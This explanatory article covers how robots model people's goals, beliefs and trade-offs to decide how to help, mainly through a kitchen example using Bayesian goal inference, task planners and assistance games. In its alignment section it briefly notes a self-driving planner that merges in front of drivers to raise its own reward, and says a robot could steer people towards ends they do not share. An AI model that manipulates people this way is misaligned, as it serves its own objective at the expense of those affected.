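# How robots can model human goals, tasks and utilities to decide what to do

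## What a robot needs to know about the people around it

A robot that works near people has to choose its actions while they choose theirs. To choose well, it needs to predict what they will do, and roboticists call the system that makes these predictions a human model. The model may be a set of equations about what people value or a neural network trained on recordings of how they move. The robot uses it to pick the action that should turn out best given what people will probably do. Human modeling draws on robotics, economics and cognitive science, and applies to self-driving cars, factory arms and household robots.

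Cooking shows most of the difficulty of working out what a person wants. Suppose someone has set out eggs, butter and a bowl, and a robot with two arms is there to help. The cook may be making pancakes, muffins or an omelette, and so far the preparations for all three look the same. Researchers often test their methods on cooking for this reason. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) lists chopping vegetables, boiling water and mixing ingredients as steps that many recipes share, so seeing one of them reveals little about the dish. If the robot fetches a muffin tin now, it may only clutter the counter of someone who wants an omelette, but if it waits until the dish is obvious, it will have missed most of its chances to help.

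The simplest approach is for the robot to treat the cook as a moving obstacle, tracking their body, extrapolating its path for a second or two, and keeping clear. This prevents collisions, and may be enough for a robot that only has to cross the room. But it doesn't help the robot assist with breakfast, because the position of the cook's arm doesn't reveal which ingredient is missing. It also mispredicts the cook's behaviour, because the cook reacts to the robot. When the robot reaches for a drawer that the cook also wants, the cook will usually pause or reach around it. A planner that treats the cook's path as fixed can't count on this, so it waits for a gap that may never come. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes the same problem in self-driving cars, which can fail to merge onto a highway or get stuck at a four-way stop if they plan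 only to stay out of people's way.

### Wanting, doing and helping

What the cook wants, what the cook will do next, and what the robot should do about it are separate questions. The cook's goal is the state of the world they are trying to bring about, such as a finished omelette. Knowing that goal doesn't tell the robot whether the cook will whisk the eggs or heat the pan first. The robot could also correctly predict that the cook will reach for the egg box without knowing the goal, because all three dishes use eggs. Even if it gets both the goal and the next movement right, it could still get in the way by going for the flour just as the cook turns to get it.

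Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe the first two of these problems in terms of forward and inverse models. A forward model predicts someone's behaviour from assumptions about their beliefs and goals. An inverse model infers their beliefs and goals from their behaviour. Most inverse models contain a forward model, because inferring someone's goal usually requires predicting what they would do under each possible goal and comparing that with what they did.

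In practice, inferring goals and predicting motion overlap. *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis, 2023) sorts recent work into systems that infer goals ("attach the red leg to the table") and systems that predict motion (where the hand will be next), and describes systems that do both, in either order. One infers the person's goal first and feeds it to a network that outputs a path for the body. Another first classifies the movement, for instance as reaching or installing, and infers the goal from that. According to the review, most existing work handles only limited domains and short-term predictions.

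### Interaction as a two-player game

Dragan's formulation puts all of this into one mathematical object, a game with two players. Its first ingredient is the state, a description of everything about the present situation that matters for what happens next. It has three parts:

x = (x_W, x_R, x_H)

Here x_W is the world (two eggs in the bowl, burner off), x_R is the robot (where its arms are, what it is holding) and x_H is the human. At each step both players take an action, u_R for the robot and u_H for the human. A rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation is a policy. Each player also has a reward, a number for how good a step is for that player:

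r_R(x, u_R, u_H; θ_R) for the robot

r_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ_H) for the human

Each player's reward depends on both players' actions. Turning to the stove is worth less to the cook if a robot arm is in the way, and fetching flour is worth nothing to the robot if the cook already has it. The parameters after the semicolon, θ_R and θ_H, determine what each player values. For the cook, θ_H might be just the dish, or it might also include how much they mind a mess compared with a delay. These parameters are hidden, meaning that neither player necessarily knows the other's. Each player tries to make their own total reward, R_R or R_H, large, where the total is the sum of their rewards from the first step to the last.

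A game theorist would look for an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player could do better by changing only their own. The robot could compute one, assume that the cook will follow the human's policy, and follow its own. Dragan gives three reasons not to do this.

The computation is intractable. If the cook and the robot each have ten possible actions per step, a twenty-step breakfast allows 10^40 joint sequences. Clever algorithms can avoid checking these one at a time, but real arms move continuously, which allows far more than ten actions per step, and the hidden parameters make the problem harder still.

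Dragan notes that whenever the robot's reward differs from the person's, the game will have many equilibria, and the robot cannot tell which one the person has in mind. Suppose the gap between the counter and the fridge is wide enough for only one, and the cook and the robot would each rather go first. It is an equilibrium for the cook to go while the robot waits, and so is the reverse, so a robot that computes both still does not know whether to move.

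Finally, people do not make everyday decisions by solving the whole game. In Dragan's example, someone taking a mug from a robot may grab it in the way that is most comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to change their grip to put it on a shelf. A player who solved the whole game would have considered the shelf when choosing a grip. This objection is the most damaging of the three, because even an exact solution would predict what such a player would do rather than what a real person does. Faster computers would ease the first objection, and habit or convention (such as people going first) can often settle the second.

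### People who usually choose well

What robots use instead is mostly a much cruder picture of a person, in which people tend to pick better actions over worse ones without doing so every time. The usual name is noisy rationality, and the rule is

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each option is its exp(β × value) divided by the sum of exp(β × value) over all options. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices depend on value.

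Say the cook wants to beat some eggs. There is a whisk in the nearest drawer, worth 2 to them, and a fork across the room, worth 1. With β = 0, the values have no effect and the cook is equally likely to take either. With β = 1 the cook takes the whisk 73% of the time, with β = 3 about 95%, and with β = 10 all but about once in 22,000 times. These probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the difference between the two values. Doubling every value therefore has the same effect as doubling β, so a β quoted without the scale of the rewards means very little. Dragan writes the rule without β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, so the size of the rewards alone determines how strongly the person favours the better option. Her version also applies to the person's whole course of action rather than to a single choice, so courses with a higher total R_H are more likely.

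The rule predicts that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, which is roughly true of people. It never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so the model can still account for a strange move by the cook. Anyone who knows what a person values can also use the rule to make predictions for a kitchen where nobody has collected data.

The model is still wrong about people in a way that adjusting β cannot fix. Ho and Griffiths write that the assumption of rationality "turns out to be false". From the 1970s on, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented systematic departures from it. For example, people value gains and losses differently, and they treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Lowering β makes the simulated cook more erratic, but a real cook may make the same mistake every morning.

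Better predictions are possible, but they require more data. Ho and Griffiths describe a study of more than 10,000 pairs of gambles in which an unconstrained neural network, given all the data, predicted people's choices better than every existing psychological theory. A model that mixed the classic theories did equally well with far less data. Robotics usually has little data to work with because, as Hoffman and colleagues point out, good training data about people are hard to collect, especially in specialised settings such as collaboration with a robot. This scarcity largely explains why a rule that everyone knows to be false has remained standard. Ho and Griffiths report that engineers regularly ask them for the most up-to-date model of human behaviour that can be plugged into a controller, and that they have to answer that there isn't one.

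### From an action back to a goal

Noisy rationality is a forward model. Bayes' rule turns it round. The robot holds a belief b, a probability for each thing the person might want, and on seeing an action it updates that belief:

b′(θ_H) ∝ b(θ_H) × P(u_H | x, u_R, θ_H)

In words, the new belief in a goal is proportional to the old belief multiplied by how probable the observed action would be if that were the goal. (The upright bar reads "given".)

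The kitchen robot starts by assigning a probability of one third each to pancakes, muffins and an omelette. The cook cracks an egg, which is equally likely for all three dishes, so the probabilities don't change. The cook then chooses between flour and cheese. Suppose the flour is worth 2 to someone making pancakes or muffins and 0 to someone making an omelette, and the cheese is worth the reverse. With β = 1, the rule gives a pancake or muffin maker an 88% probability of reaching for the flour, and an omelette maker 12%. When the cook takes the flour, the robot updates its probabilities to 47% for pancakes, 47% for muffins and 6% for an omelette.

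The flour makes an omelette very unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the person is making pancakes or muffins. Both need milk, so the robot can fetch the milk now and leave the muffin tin where it is.

β also sets how much each action counts as evidence. With β = 0 in the same example, the robot's belief would never change, whatever the cook did. With β = 5, a single reach for the flour would lower the probability of an omelette to about 1 in 44,000, and a cook who had merely picked up the wrong packet would have to do a good deal to correct the robot's belief. Setting β too high therefore makes the robot too confident on too little evidence. Whatever the value of β, the robot cannot infer that the cook is making waffles if the designer left waffles off the list.

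### Where the methods came from

Researchers described agents by their aims before they used probabilities to infer those aims. Belief-desire-intention systems, which grew out of the philosophy of action in the late 1980s, represented an agent by what it believes, what it wants and which plans it has committed to. In the 2000s, roboticists built human-aware task planners, which assign steps to both person and robot and penalise plans that leave the person waiting or overworked. Probabilistic goal inference developed alongside these planners. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function from behaviour. In 2007, Chris Baker, Joshua Tenenbaum and Rebecca Saxe modelled human goal inference as planning in reverse, and Dragan's models build directly on that work. The newest systems add foundation models, which are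 large networks pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular jobs, and interest has grown in goals that nobody listed in advance. In one kitchen scenario from *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), the cook asks for "a quick Italian dinner" and puts water on to boil, and the robot fetches pasta and then asks whether the sauce should be red or white. The system still uses a planning tree to weigh actions against inferred goals.

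### Robots in late 2026

Most robots at work today don't need a model of the people around them. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, most of which repeat a single task such as spray-painting cars. Humanoid shipments are projected to grow from about 2,500 in 2024 to 82,000 in 2026. These more versatile robots are still error-prone, and small error rates add up. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time gets 100 of them wrong.

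Even so, robots' physical skills are improving quickly. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a new model that turns camera images and instructions into movement, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as the company's most capable model of that kind. The model had already controlled humanoid robots in two Mercedes-Benz plants, one in Germany and one in Hungary. The robots picked metal brackets out of bins and laid them in trays in order, according to *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* in the Slovenian magazine Monitor. The plant tests had a 96% success rate (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026).

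Homes are harder. The California company Figure took its humanoids into 30 homes they had never been in, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's large dataset of human behaviour. A partly finished task earned no credit, and one safety intervention by a human made the trial a failure, according to the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技 in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The same article says the robots had learned the three chores beforehand in other places. Robots have made less progress with cooking. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated it at an "early research stage" in February 2026, since no general-purpose robot had yet made a pasta dish or a salad from start to finish. Cooking was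 not among Figure's chores in September.

All these percentages measure whether a robot can carry out a chore that somebody has already chosen for it, but not whether it can work out which chore the people in the house want done. Working that out becomes more of a problem as robots get more capable, because a robot that can do more chores has more to choose from.

### Why alignment researchers care

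Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, have another reason to be interested. Designers normally write a robot's reward function by hand, and Dragan argues that people are terrible at this. The standard warning is King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded for a clear counter will put the flour away even when the cook needs it for a second batch. Dragan proposes that a robot meant to help someone should optimise whatever that person wants, with no fixed reward of its own. It should stay uncertain about what the person wants and treat everything they do as evidence, including their orders, their corrections and even the reward function they tried to write down. Alignment researchers have developed this idea into the assistance game, in which the person and the robot both try to maximise the person's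 utility, but only the person knows what it is.

The robot therefore uses its model of the human to determine its objective as well as to stay out of the way. If it misjudges what the cook wants, it will pursue the wrong goal. Even a good model does not guarantee that the robot will serve people well, though. In the driving work that Dragan summarises, the car predicts how other drivers will respond and uses this to raise its own reward, sometimes by merging in front of them because it expects them to slow down. A robot could use the same mathematics to steer people towards ends they do not share.

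It is also unclear what the robot should identify. Hoffman and colleagues complain that papers use "intention" and "goal" to mean very different things, such as a strategy, a choice of object or a preference. The cook with the eggs wants an omelette, but may also want breakfast within ten minutes, a clean pan and the pleasure of making it without much help. A robot that is 99% confident the cook wants an omelette has inferred only the first of these. It can represent the others only if its designers defined θ_H to include them.

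## Choosing how to represent goals, tasks and utilities

In the equations above, θ_H stands for whatever the robot doesn't know about the person. The designers have to decide what goes into it before the robot can infer anything. For the cook with the eggs, it could be the name of a dish, the steps of a recipe, weights on speed and mess, a vector from a neural network, or a sentence in English.

| Representation | What the robot might store about one cook | What somebody has to supply |
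|---|---|---|
| List of goals | omelette 80%, pancakes 10%, muffins 10% | the list, and the value of each action for each dish |
| Task hierarchy | whisking eggs now; pan still to heat; robot to fetch cheese | recipes split into steps, with costs |
| Weighted features | −1 per minute, −0.5 per dirty item | the features, and some choices to fit the weights to |
| Latent vector | (0.31, −1.20, 0.07, …) | many recordings of people cooking |
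| Free text | "wants a quick omelette, likes to whisk the eggs herself" | a language model that turns text into predictions |

The robot can tell two cooks apart only if its representation gives them different values, so this decision limits everything it does later.

### A list of dishes

With a fixed list, the robot updates one probability per dish after each action, as it did when the cook took the flour. The designer can write the action values by hand or train a classifier on examples. Hoffman and colleagues describe a study that used 400 recorded reaches to learn to predict which of four object positions a person was reaching for.

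The list grows quickly once dishes come in variants. If a breakfast has twenty yes-or-no details (cheese or not, well done or not), there are just over a million possible breakfasts. AssistanceZero, an assistant for building houses in the game Minecraft, works with a goal space far too large to list.

A list of dishes also doesn't capture how someone cooks. Some people whisk the eggs before they heat the pan, and others heat the pan first. If the robot assumes that omelette makers always whisk first, it will treat reaching for the pan as evidence against an omelette. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* handles this by giving each goal a set of policies and averaging over them. Suppose a whisk-first cook starts with the pan 10% of the time and a pan-first cook 90% of the time. If both kinds of cook are equally common, the robot expects an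 omelette maker to start with the pan 50% of the time, and it no longer draws the wrong conclusion. The resulting belief is still only about dishes, so to help with the next step, the robot also has to track which policy this cook is following.

### Recipes, steps and who does what

A task hierarchy describes how someone gets to the goal. It splits the whole job into subtasks, then into single actions such as picking up the whisk. In *Planning Human Centered Robot Activities*, Montreuil, Clodic and Alami built the Human-Aware Task Planner on this structure. It plans the person's actions as well as the robot's, and the robot then proposes the plan for the person to accept or change. In *Reasoning about humans and its use in a cognitive control architecture*, Alami, Clodic and colleagues call the result a shared plan. It contains one stream of actions for each participant, sometimes with links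 where one participant's action depends on another's.

The planner looks for the plan with the lowest score:

score = Σ cost(action) + Σ penalty(broken social rule)

Each participant has their own cost for each action, which reflects how hard the action is and how much they mind doing it. Washing up has a high cost for a cook who can do it but hates it. The designers set the social rules, which penalise undesirable states, such as a robot holding food and a cleaning product at once, and undesirable sequences of actions. The rules also penalise plans that split the effort unevenly or make the person synchronise with the robot too often.

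Suppose the cook needs milk. The robot can fetch it (cost 2) and put it on the counter (1) for the cook to pick up (1), for a total of 4. Or it can fetch the milk (2) and hand it over directly (3, plus 1 for the cook's part), for a total of 6. The counter plan has the lower cost, but one of the rules penalises putting an object down when the person will pick it up straight afterwards. A penalty of 3 raises that plan's total to 7, so the robot hands the milk over.

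Montreuil and colleagues tested the planner in a simulation where Bob sits on a sofa and wants a drink. The glass is in a closed cupboard and the bottle is on a table. They gave a standard planner without the social rules 30 seconds. In the best plan it found, Bob did parts of several subtasks without finishing any, and the robot left the bottle on the sofa for him to pick up. The Human-Aware Task Planner searched all the possibilities in 16.5 seconds and assigned the glass to Bob and almost all the work with the bottle to the robot. When Bob said in advance that he would get the glass himself, the search took 3.9 seconds, because he had settled some of the choices. These times come from an early version that did not yet run on a robot.

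Alami and colleagues later used the planner on a real robot that had to clear a table with a person. Only the robot could reach the roll of tape on the table, and only the person could reach the bin. The robot moved the tape to where the person could see and reach it, and asked them to throw it away. The planner could not have worked out this division of labour from just a list containing the goal "clear the table".

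The planner starts from a stated goal and costs set by designers, so it can't discover that this cook likes to heat the pan first. *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that infers such things using a hierarchy called an And-Or graph. The graph has "And" nodes, whose steps all have to happen, and "Or" nodes, which offer alternatives with a probability for each. Picking one alternative at every Or node gives one hypothesis about the person's current subtask, next action and beliefs about the objects. The robot samples the movements that would follow from each hypothesis and compares them with what the person did. This takes a lot of computation even for small jobs. In the paper's video game, where a person and a robot make apple juice together, the person needs at least 62 actions, and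 there are about a billion possible states.

The robot in the game gave an explanation whenever the person's inferred plan differed from its own. Among the 27 participants, those who got these explanations finished their first order faster than those who got none, but the overall difference between the study's three groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.152). By the second order there was no sign of a difference in speed. Participants did rate the robot as more helpful.

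The design would also annoy anyone with their own way of cooking. Gao and colleagues assume the robot's plan is the correct one, so the robot treats any departure from it as a mistake. It replans if the person persists, but when it decides to explain, it doesn't distinguish between a person who wants something else, one who has done a step wrongly and one who doesn't know what the step requires.

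In *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017) model an observer who infers the structure of a person's desire. They separate a desire (to have breakfast) from the goals that could satisfy it (eating at the café, or cooking at home), and build desires by combining simple goals with And, Or and Then. For example, someone may want either coffee and milk or just tea, followed by a scone. Three sequences satisfy this desire, because the coffee and milk can come in either order. The person chooses among the sequences by noisy rationality, and the observer starts out favouring shorter descriptions of the desire.

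This lets an observer work out whether an order matters. Suppose the cook fetches eggs and then butter, when either order would be equally easy. The probability of this order is one half if the desire is "eggs and butter", and 1 if it is "eggs then butter". The odds that the order matters therefore double each morning the cook repeats it, and after five mornings they are 32 times higher.

In an experiment, 33 online participants watched an agent visit places on a map and rated explanations of its route. The model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.92, compared with 0.80 for a version that only favoured short explanations. However, participants rated only three explanations per route, which Velez-Ginorio and colleagues had chosen because the model ranked them highest. People might have come up with other explanations themselves.

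### Two cooks, one omelette

Two people can want the same omelette and still need different help, because they make different trade-offs. The usual way to represent trade-offs is a weighted sum of features:

R_H = θ · φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

The features φ are things the robot can measure, such as minutes until breakfast and dirty items in the sink. The weights θ represent how much the person cares about each feature.

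Suppose that with one pan the omelette takes 12 minutes and leaves 2 things to wash, and with two pans it takes 8 minutes and leaves 5. Aisha loses 1 point for each minute and 0.5 for each dirty item, so one pan is worth −13 to her and two pans −10.5. Ben loses 0.5 for each minute and 1 for each item, so one pan is worth −8 to him and two pans −9. With β = 1, Aisha will use two pans 92% of the time and Ben will use one pan 73% of the time. The robot should therefore get out the second pan for Aisha but not for Ben. If it knew only that each wanted an omelette, it would treat them the same way.

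Knowing the weights isn't enough either. If Ben always whisks before he heats the pan, a robot can't learn that from his weights on time and washing-up, and it will get in his way if it heats the pan early to save him a minute. The robot needs to know the dish to decide which ingredients to fetch, the order of steps to decide when to fetch them, and the weights to decide whether a faster method is worth the extra washing-up.

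A few choices can reveal a lot about the weights. When Ben uses one pan, he accepts 4 extra minutes to avoid 3 dirty items. If he always chose perfectly, 3 dirty items would have to bother him more than 4 minutes do, which rules out every pair of weights on the wrong side of a line. Hoffman and colleagues describe a robot that learned this way from people's corrections. The person only had to indicate a rough direction, and each correction ruled out part of the space of possible weights. If people choose noisily, the robot should treat the weights on the wrong side as less probable instead of ruling them out.

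Weights also carry over to new situations. Ben's weights would apply to pancakes at a campsite if the robot can count minutes and dirty items there.

The main drawback is that designers have to think of the right features, and missing features are a common source of error. A weighted sum of separate features also can't represent things that are only valuable together. In an example from Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, Bob likes coffee with milk but doesn't value either alone. No pair of weights on "has coffee" and "has milk" gives zero for each alone and a positive number for both. Designers can add a feature for having both, but ten ingredients have 1,013 combinations of two or more.

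### Vectors and sentences

Designers can also have a neural network learn which facts about a person matter. One part of the network compresses recordings of someone's behaviour into a short vector, called a latent vector, and another part uses it to predict what they will do next. If Ben steps back whenever the robot's arm moves, the vector can capture this even if no one thought to include it as a feature. Hoffman and colleagues describe a network that learned a vector for each person's style of correcting a robot, such as whether they tended to correct it early or late.

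*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares such vectors with explicit representations. Latent vectors can model abstract preferences but are of little use outside the task the network learned. Explicit representations can serve many purposes, but they are hard to define and to construct reliably. A vector that predicts where Ben's hand will go next would not help another program write his shopping list, and Ben couldn't read the vector and correct it. Latent vectors also need the most data about people, which robotics has little of.

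Ben can easily correct a sentence, and it can express nearly anything about him, including that he'll make scrambled eggs if the omelette tears. But a sentence doesn't give the probability of each action, which Bayes' rule requires.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a language model to fill this gap. A person and a robot look at a construction from different sides, and the robot has to infer what the person is trying to build. For each candidate target, the language model predicts what the person would plausibly do, then judges how well this fits what they did. The robot uses these judgements as approximate likelihoods. This takes two language model calls per candidate at each step, so a list of 30 dishes would need 60 calls per step, while a hand-written model would need only 30 small calculations. The robot still chooses among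 given candidates, although language models can also propose goals.

### Looking for milk in the wrong cupboard

So far the cooks have known where everything is. Now suppose that while Aisha was out, a flatmate swapped the long-life milk and the sugar, so the sugar is now in the left cupboard and the milk in the right. Aisha comes back and opens the left cupboard.

Suppose Aisha is equally likely to want milk or sugar, and that 88% of the time people open the cupboard where they expect to find what they want, as in the flour example. A robot that assumes Aisha knows where things are will conclude, with 88% confidence, that she wants sugar. But the robot saw that she was out during the swap, so it should consider what she wants together with what she believes. Say it is 90% sure that she still has the old arrangement in mind.

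| She wants | She thinks the milk is | Before | Chance of opening left | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk | left | 45% | 88% | 79% |
| milk | right | 5% | 12% | 1% |
| sugar | left | 45% | 12% | 11% |
| sugar | right | 5% | 88% | 9% |

The probability that she wants milk is now 80%. She looks at the sugar and closes the cupboard without taking it. Someone who wanted sugar would do that only 12% of the time, so the probability of milk rises to 97%, and the robot can tell her where the milk is. The robot that assumed she knew about the swap is back at 50–50, because opening the cupboard was evidence that she wanted sugar and closing it was equally strong evidence that she wanted milk.

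Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, developed the general form of this calculation. For a single action A, it is

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

The last factor is the probability the observer initially assigns to each combination of the person's initial belief B₀, their desire D and the situation S. Read from right to left, the factors describe how the person sees something (P) that depends on the situation, revises their belief from B₀ to B₁, and acts on the new belief and the desire with noisy rationality. On the left-hand side, B stands for both beliefs.

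In their best-known example, a student leaves his office for lunch. He walks past a Korean food truck, looks round the corner, sees a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner, though it wasn't on campus that day. The model makes the same inference. A version that assumes the student knows where the trucks are can't do this, because it can't represent false beliefs. The full model also matched people's judgements well across many such scenarios in two experiments. The experiments couldn't test whether these judgements were correct, because the student was an animated triangle with no real beliefs.

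Joint inference takes a lot of computation because each added object multiplies the number of arrangements the person might believe in. Ten objects that could each be in five places have almost ten million possible arrangements. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) splits the person's belief into separate probabilities for each object's location, which would take only 50 numbers in this example. But separate probabilities can't represent how one object's location depends on another's. For example, someone who finds the sugar where the milk used to be may guess that the two have swapped places, which is a belief about both locations together.

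Robots could do a simpler version of this well before 2017. In *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009), the robot Leonardo ran a separate copy of its own belief system for each person, and each copy received only the information that the person could see. In one test, a person watched an experimenter lock cookies in box A and chips in box B, then left the room. The experimenter swapped the contents, and the person came back and tried to open box A. Leonardo inferred that the person wanted cookies and used a remote control to open another box that contained some. When it had no remote control, it pointed to the box where the cookies now were.

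Breazeal and colleagues also put 20 people in the robot's position. Fourteen of them handed over the cookies, and three handed over the chips. In another test, the person at the box had seen the swap and wanted what was now inside, but four of the 20 offered the wrong snack. Several said they had trouble remembering who believed what.

Leonardo made no such mistakes, but its task was easier in other ways. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked reflective markers on the people and objects, and there were only two snacks to choose between. Leonardo also kept only one hypothesis about the person's goal. Breazeal and colleagues write that more complex settings would need several, with probabilities.

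Kolb and colleagues tested this kind of belief tracking in a simulation closer to a normal home. A person returns to a house where most objects have moved and walks through it while a robot follows. The robot uses its own camera to estimate where the person thinks each object is. Its estimates were off by about 36 cm per object on average, and part of that error came from the simulator.

The robot then had to tell the person about misplaced objects that mattered for what they wanted to do next. When a language model considered one object at a time and reasoned before answering, 77% of the objects it picked were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant objects. Considering the whole list at once raised that to 86%, but only 56% of its picks were relevant. The robot assumed that the person noticed everything in view, which was true of the simulated person. Real people overlook things,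 so the robot would sometimes assume they know something they don't.

### Tired, new to the recipe or wary

Goals and beliefs still don't explain everything a cook does. Someone who chops slowly may be tired, new to the recipe or nervous about the robot arm next to them. The robot should take over the chopping if they are tired, offer advice if they are new to the recipe and move away if they are nervous. If its model has no variables for fatigue, experience or nervousness, the robot has to explain the slowness some other way, perhaps by inferring that the cook is making a different dish.

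Hoffman and colleagues review models of each of these states. One describes skill with a learning curve:

time = c + k × e^(−λn)

Here n is the number of repetitions, and c, k and λ differ from person to person. With c = 2 minutes, k = 4 minutes and λ = 0.5, a job takes 6 minutes at first and about 2 minutes 20 seconds after five repetitions. A robot can fit the curve as the person works and use it to reassign jobs.

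An early model of trust predicted almost 80% of the variation in people's ratings of a machine from its failures and performance. Newer planners treat trust as a hidden variable that changes as the robot succeeds or fails. Models of fatigue often rely on body measurements. One uses a worker's movements to estimate how hard the muscles are working, and another uses heart-rate variability.

Modelling all of these at once is harder than modelling each separately. Three dishes, two beliefs about the milk, and three levels each of skill, trust and fatigue make 162 combinations. Many of them would lead to the same slow chopping, so the robot would need other evidence to tell them apart. This may be why researchers usually add only the state that matters for the task.

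### How much of "intent" robots can represent

Hoffman and colleagues end their 2024 review by criticizing the whole field. In most of the work they cover, inferring someone's intent means choosing one of several goals, a position in space or one of a few strategies. Most systems also infer intent only for the next action or activity. The belief-desire-intention models of the 1990s covered more, including false beliefs, long time horizons and conditional intentions. The review leaves out research on learning preferences and learning from demonstrations, which includes much of the work on weighted features. The field's representations are therefore somewhat richer than the review suggests.

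Work from 2025 and 2026 addresses part of the criticism by modelling false beliefs again, as in the system by Kolb and colleagues. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, in which robots must help only when a false belief gets in someone's way. In one simulated scene, David is wrong about where the apple is. The robot should do nothing until he needs the apple and can't find it, and then fetch it from the fridge. The paper's best system, which keeps a table of what each person believes separate from the facts, had a precise intervention rate of about 37% and a task accuracy of about 14%. Models that worked directly from images and text stayed below about 12% and 4%. Keeping track of beliefs clearly helped, but the robot still failed most of the time.

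Robots still commonly choose from a given set of goals. The robots in *Structured LLM Reasoning* and *Robots Influencing Humans* assign probabilities to given goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies assistance games, where θ can in principle stand for anything the person values, but its robot also assigns probabilities to candidate values of θ. The kitchen system by Ghose and colleagues, which handled a request for "a quick Italian dinner", is an exception. Time horizons are also often short. The walk through the rearranged house lasted about a minute, partly because the simulator was unreliable on longer runs. The review mentions a model that predicts where household objects will be several hours ahead, so longer predictions are possible with enough data about daily routines.

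A robot that chooses from a fixed list of possible goals will assign all its probability to those goals, even when the person's actual goal isn't on the list. For example, if the list contains only pancakes, muffins and omelettes, and someone is blowing out eggs to paint them for Easter, the robot will divide its belief among the three dishes.

Conditional plans cause a different difficulty. A cook may intend to make an omelette if the cheese is still good and scrambled eggs if it isn't. The most useful help would be to check the cheese, but a robot that assigns each dish a 50% probability has no reason to do so. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues say people probably use "If" as a connective, but they leave it out of their model.

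A utility function can represent preferences that are too weak to detect easily. If Ben values the blue bowl 0.1 more than the white one and β = 1, he will choose it 52.5% of the time. The robot would have to watch roughly 1,500 breakfasts to distinguish this from a coin toss with 95% confidence. It matters little which bowl the robot fetches, but the robot should not treat one morning's choice as a rule or bother Ben with a question about it.

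Habits can mislead even a robot that tracks beliefs. Weeks after the swap, Aisha may still open the left cupboard for milk, although she knows it has moved. A robot using joint inference would attribute a false belief to her and keep telling her something she already knows. Hoffman and colleagues note that existing models don't account for habitual or impulsive behaviour. The Human-Aware Task Planner does include some social norms as penalties, but its designers wrote those rules for the robot's plans, and another household may have different ones.

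Most of these models also make the Markov assumption, which is that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. But a cook who burnt the butter yesterday may watch the pan more closely today, even if the kitchen looks the same. Designers can record in the state whether the butter burnt, but each yes-or-no memory doubles the number of states, and they can't know in advance which memories will matter.

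The possibilities multiply again with several people in the kitchen: four people with ten possible goals each make 10,000 combinations, not counting what they believe about one another. *Explainable Representations of the Social State* (Hernandez Garcia, Yu and colleagues, 2020) proposes a minimum that a robot should track about each person in such settings: their role, location, activity, focus of attention, emotional state, main purpose and current goal. The proposal covers only the present and has no explicit model of memory, so the robot would have no record of which person had asked for the milk ten minutes earlier.

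## Inferring a goal from a person's actions

Once it has a list of goals, the robot can work out which one the cook is pursuing by asking which of them would make the cook's actions sensible. Researchers call this inverse planning, and the usual procedure has five steps:

1. List the candidate goals and give each one a starting probability, called its prior.
2. For each goal, work out how likely someone with that goal would be to take each possible action now.
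3. Watch what the person does, and look up how probable that action was under each goal. This number is the likelihood.
4. Multiply each goal's probability by its likelihood, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities.

Step 4 applies Bayes' rule, as before. Here is the calculation for a cook who takes some flour and then a frying pan. The likelihoods are invented, and they are lower than in the earlier choice between flour and cheese because the cook can now reach for anything in the kitchen.

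| | Pancakes | Muffins | Omelette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Likelihood of taking flour | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Belief after the flour | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.053 |
| Likelihood of taking a pan | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Belief after the pan | 0.811 | 0.081 | 0.108 |

To account for the flour, the robot multiplies each goal's prior probability of one third by its likelihood, which gives 0.15 for pancakes, 0.15 for muffins and 0.017 for an omelette. It then divides each result by their total, 0.317. Neither action alone would have been enough to identify the goal, because the flour leaves pancakes and muffins equally likely, and the pan without the flour would have made an omelette most likely, at 52%.

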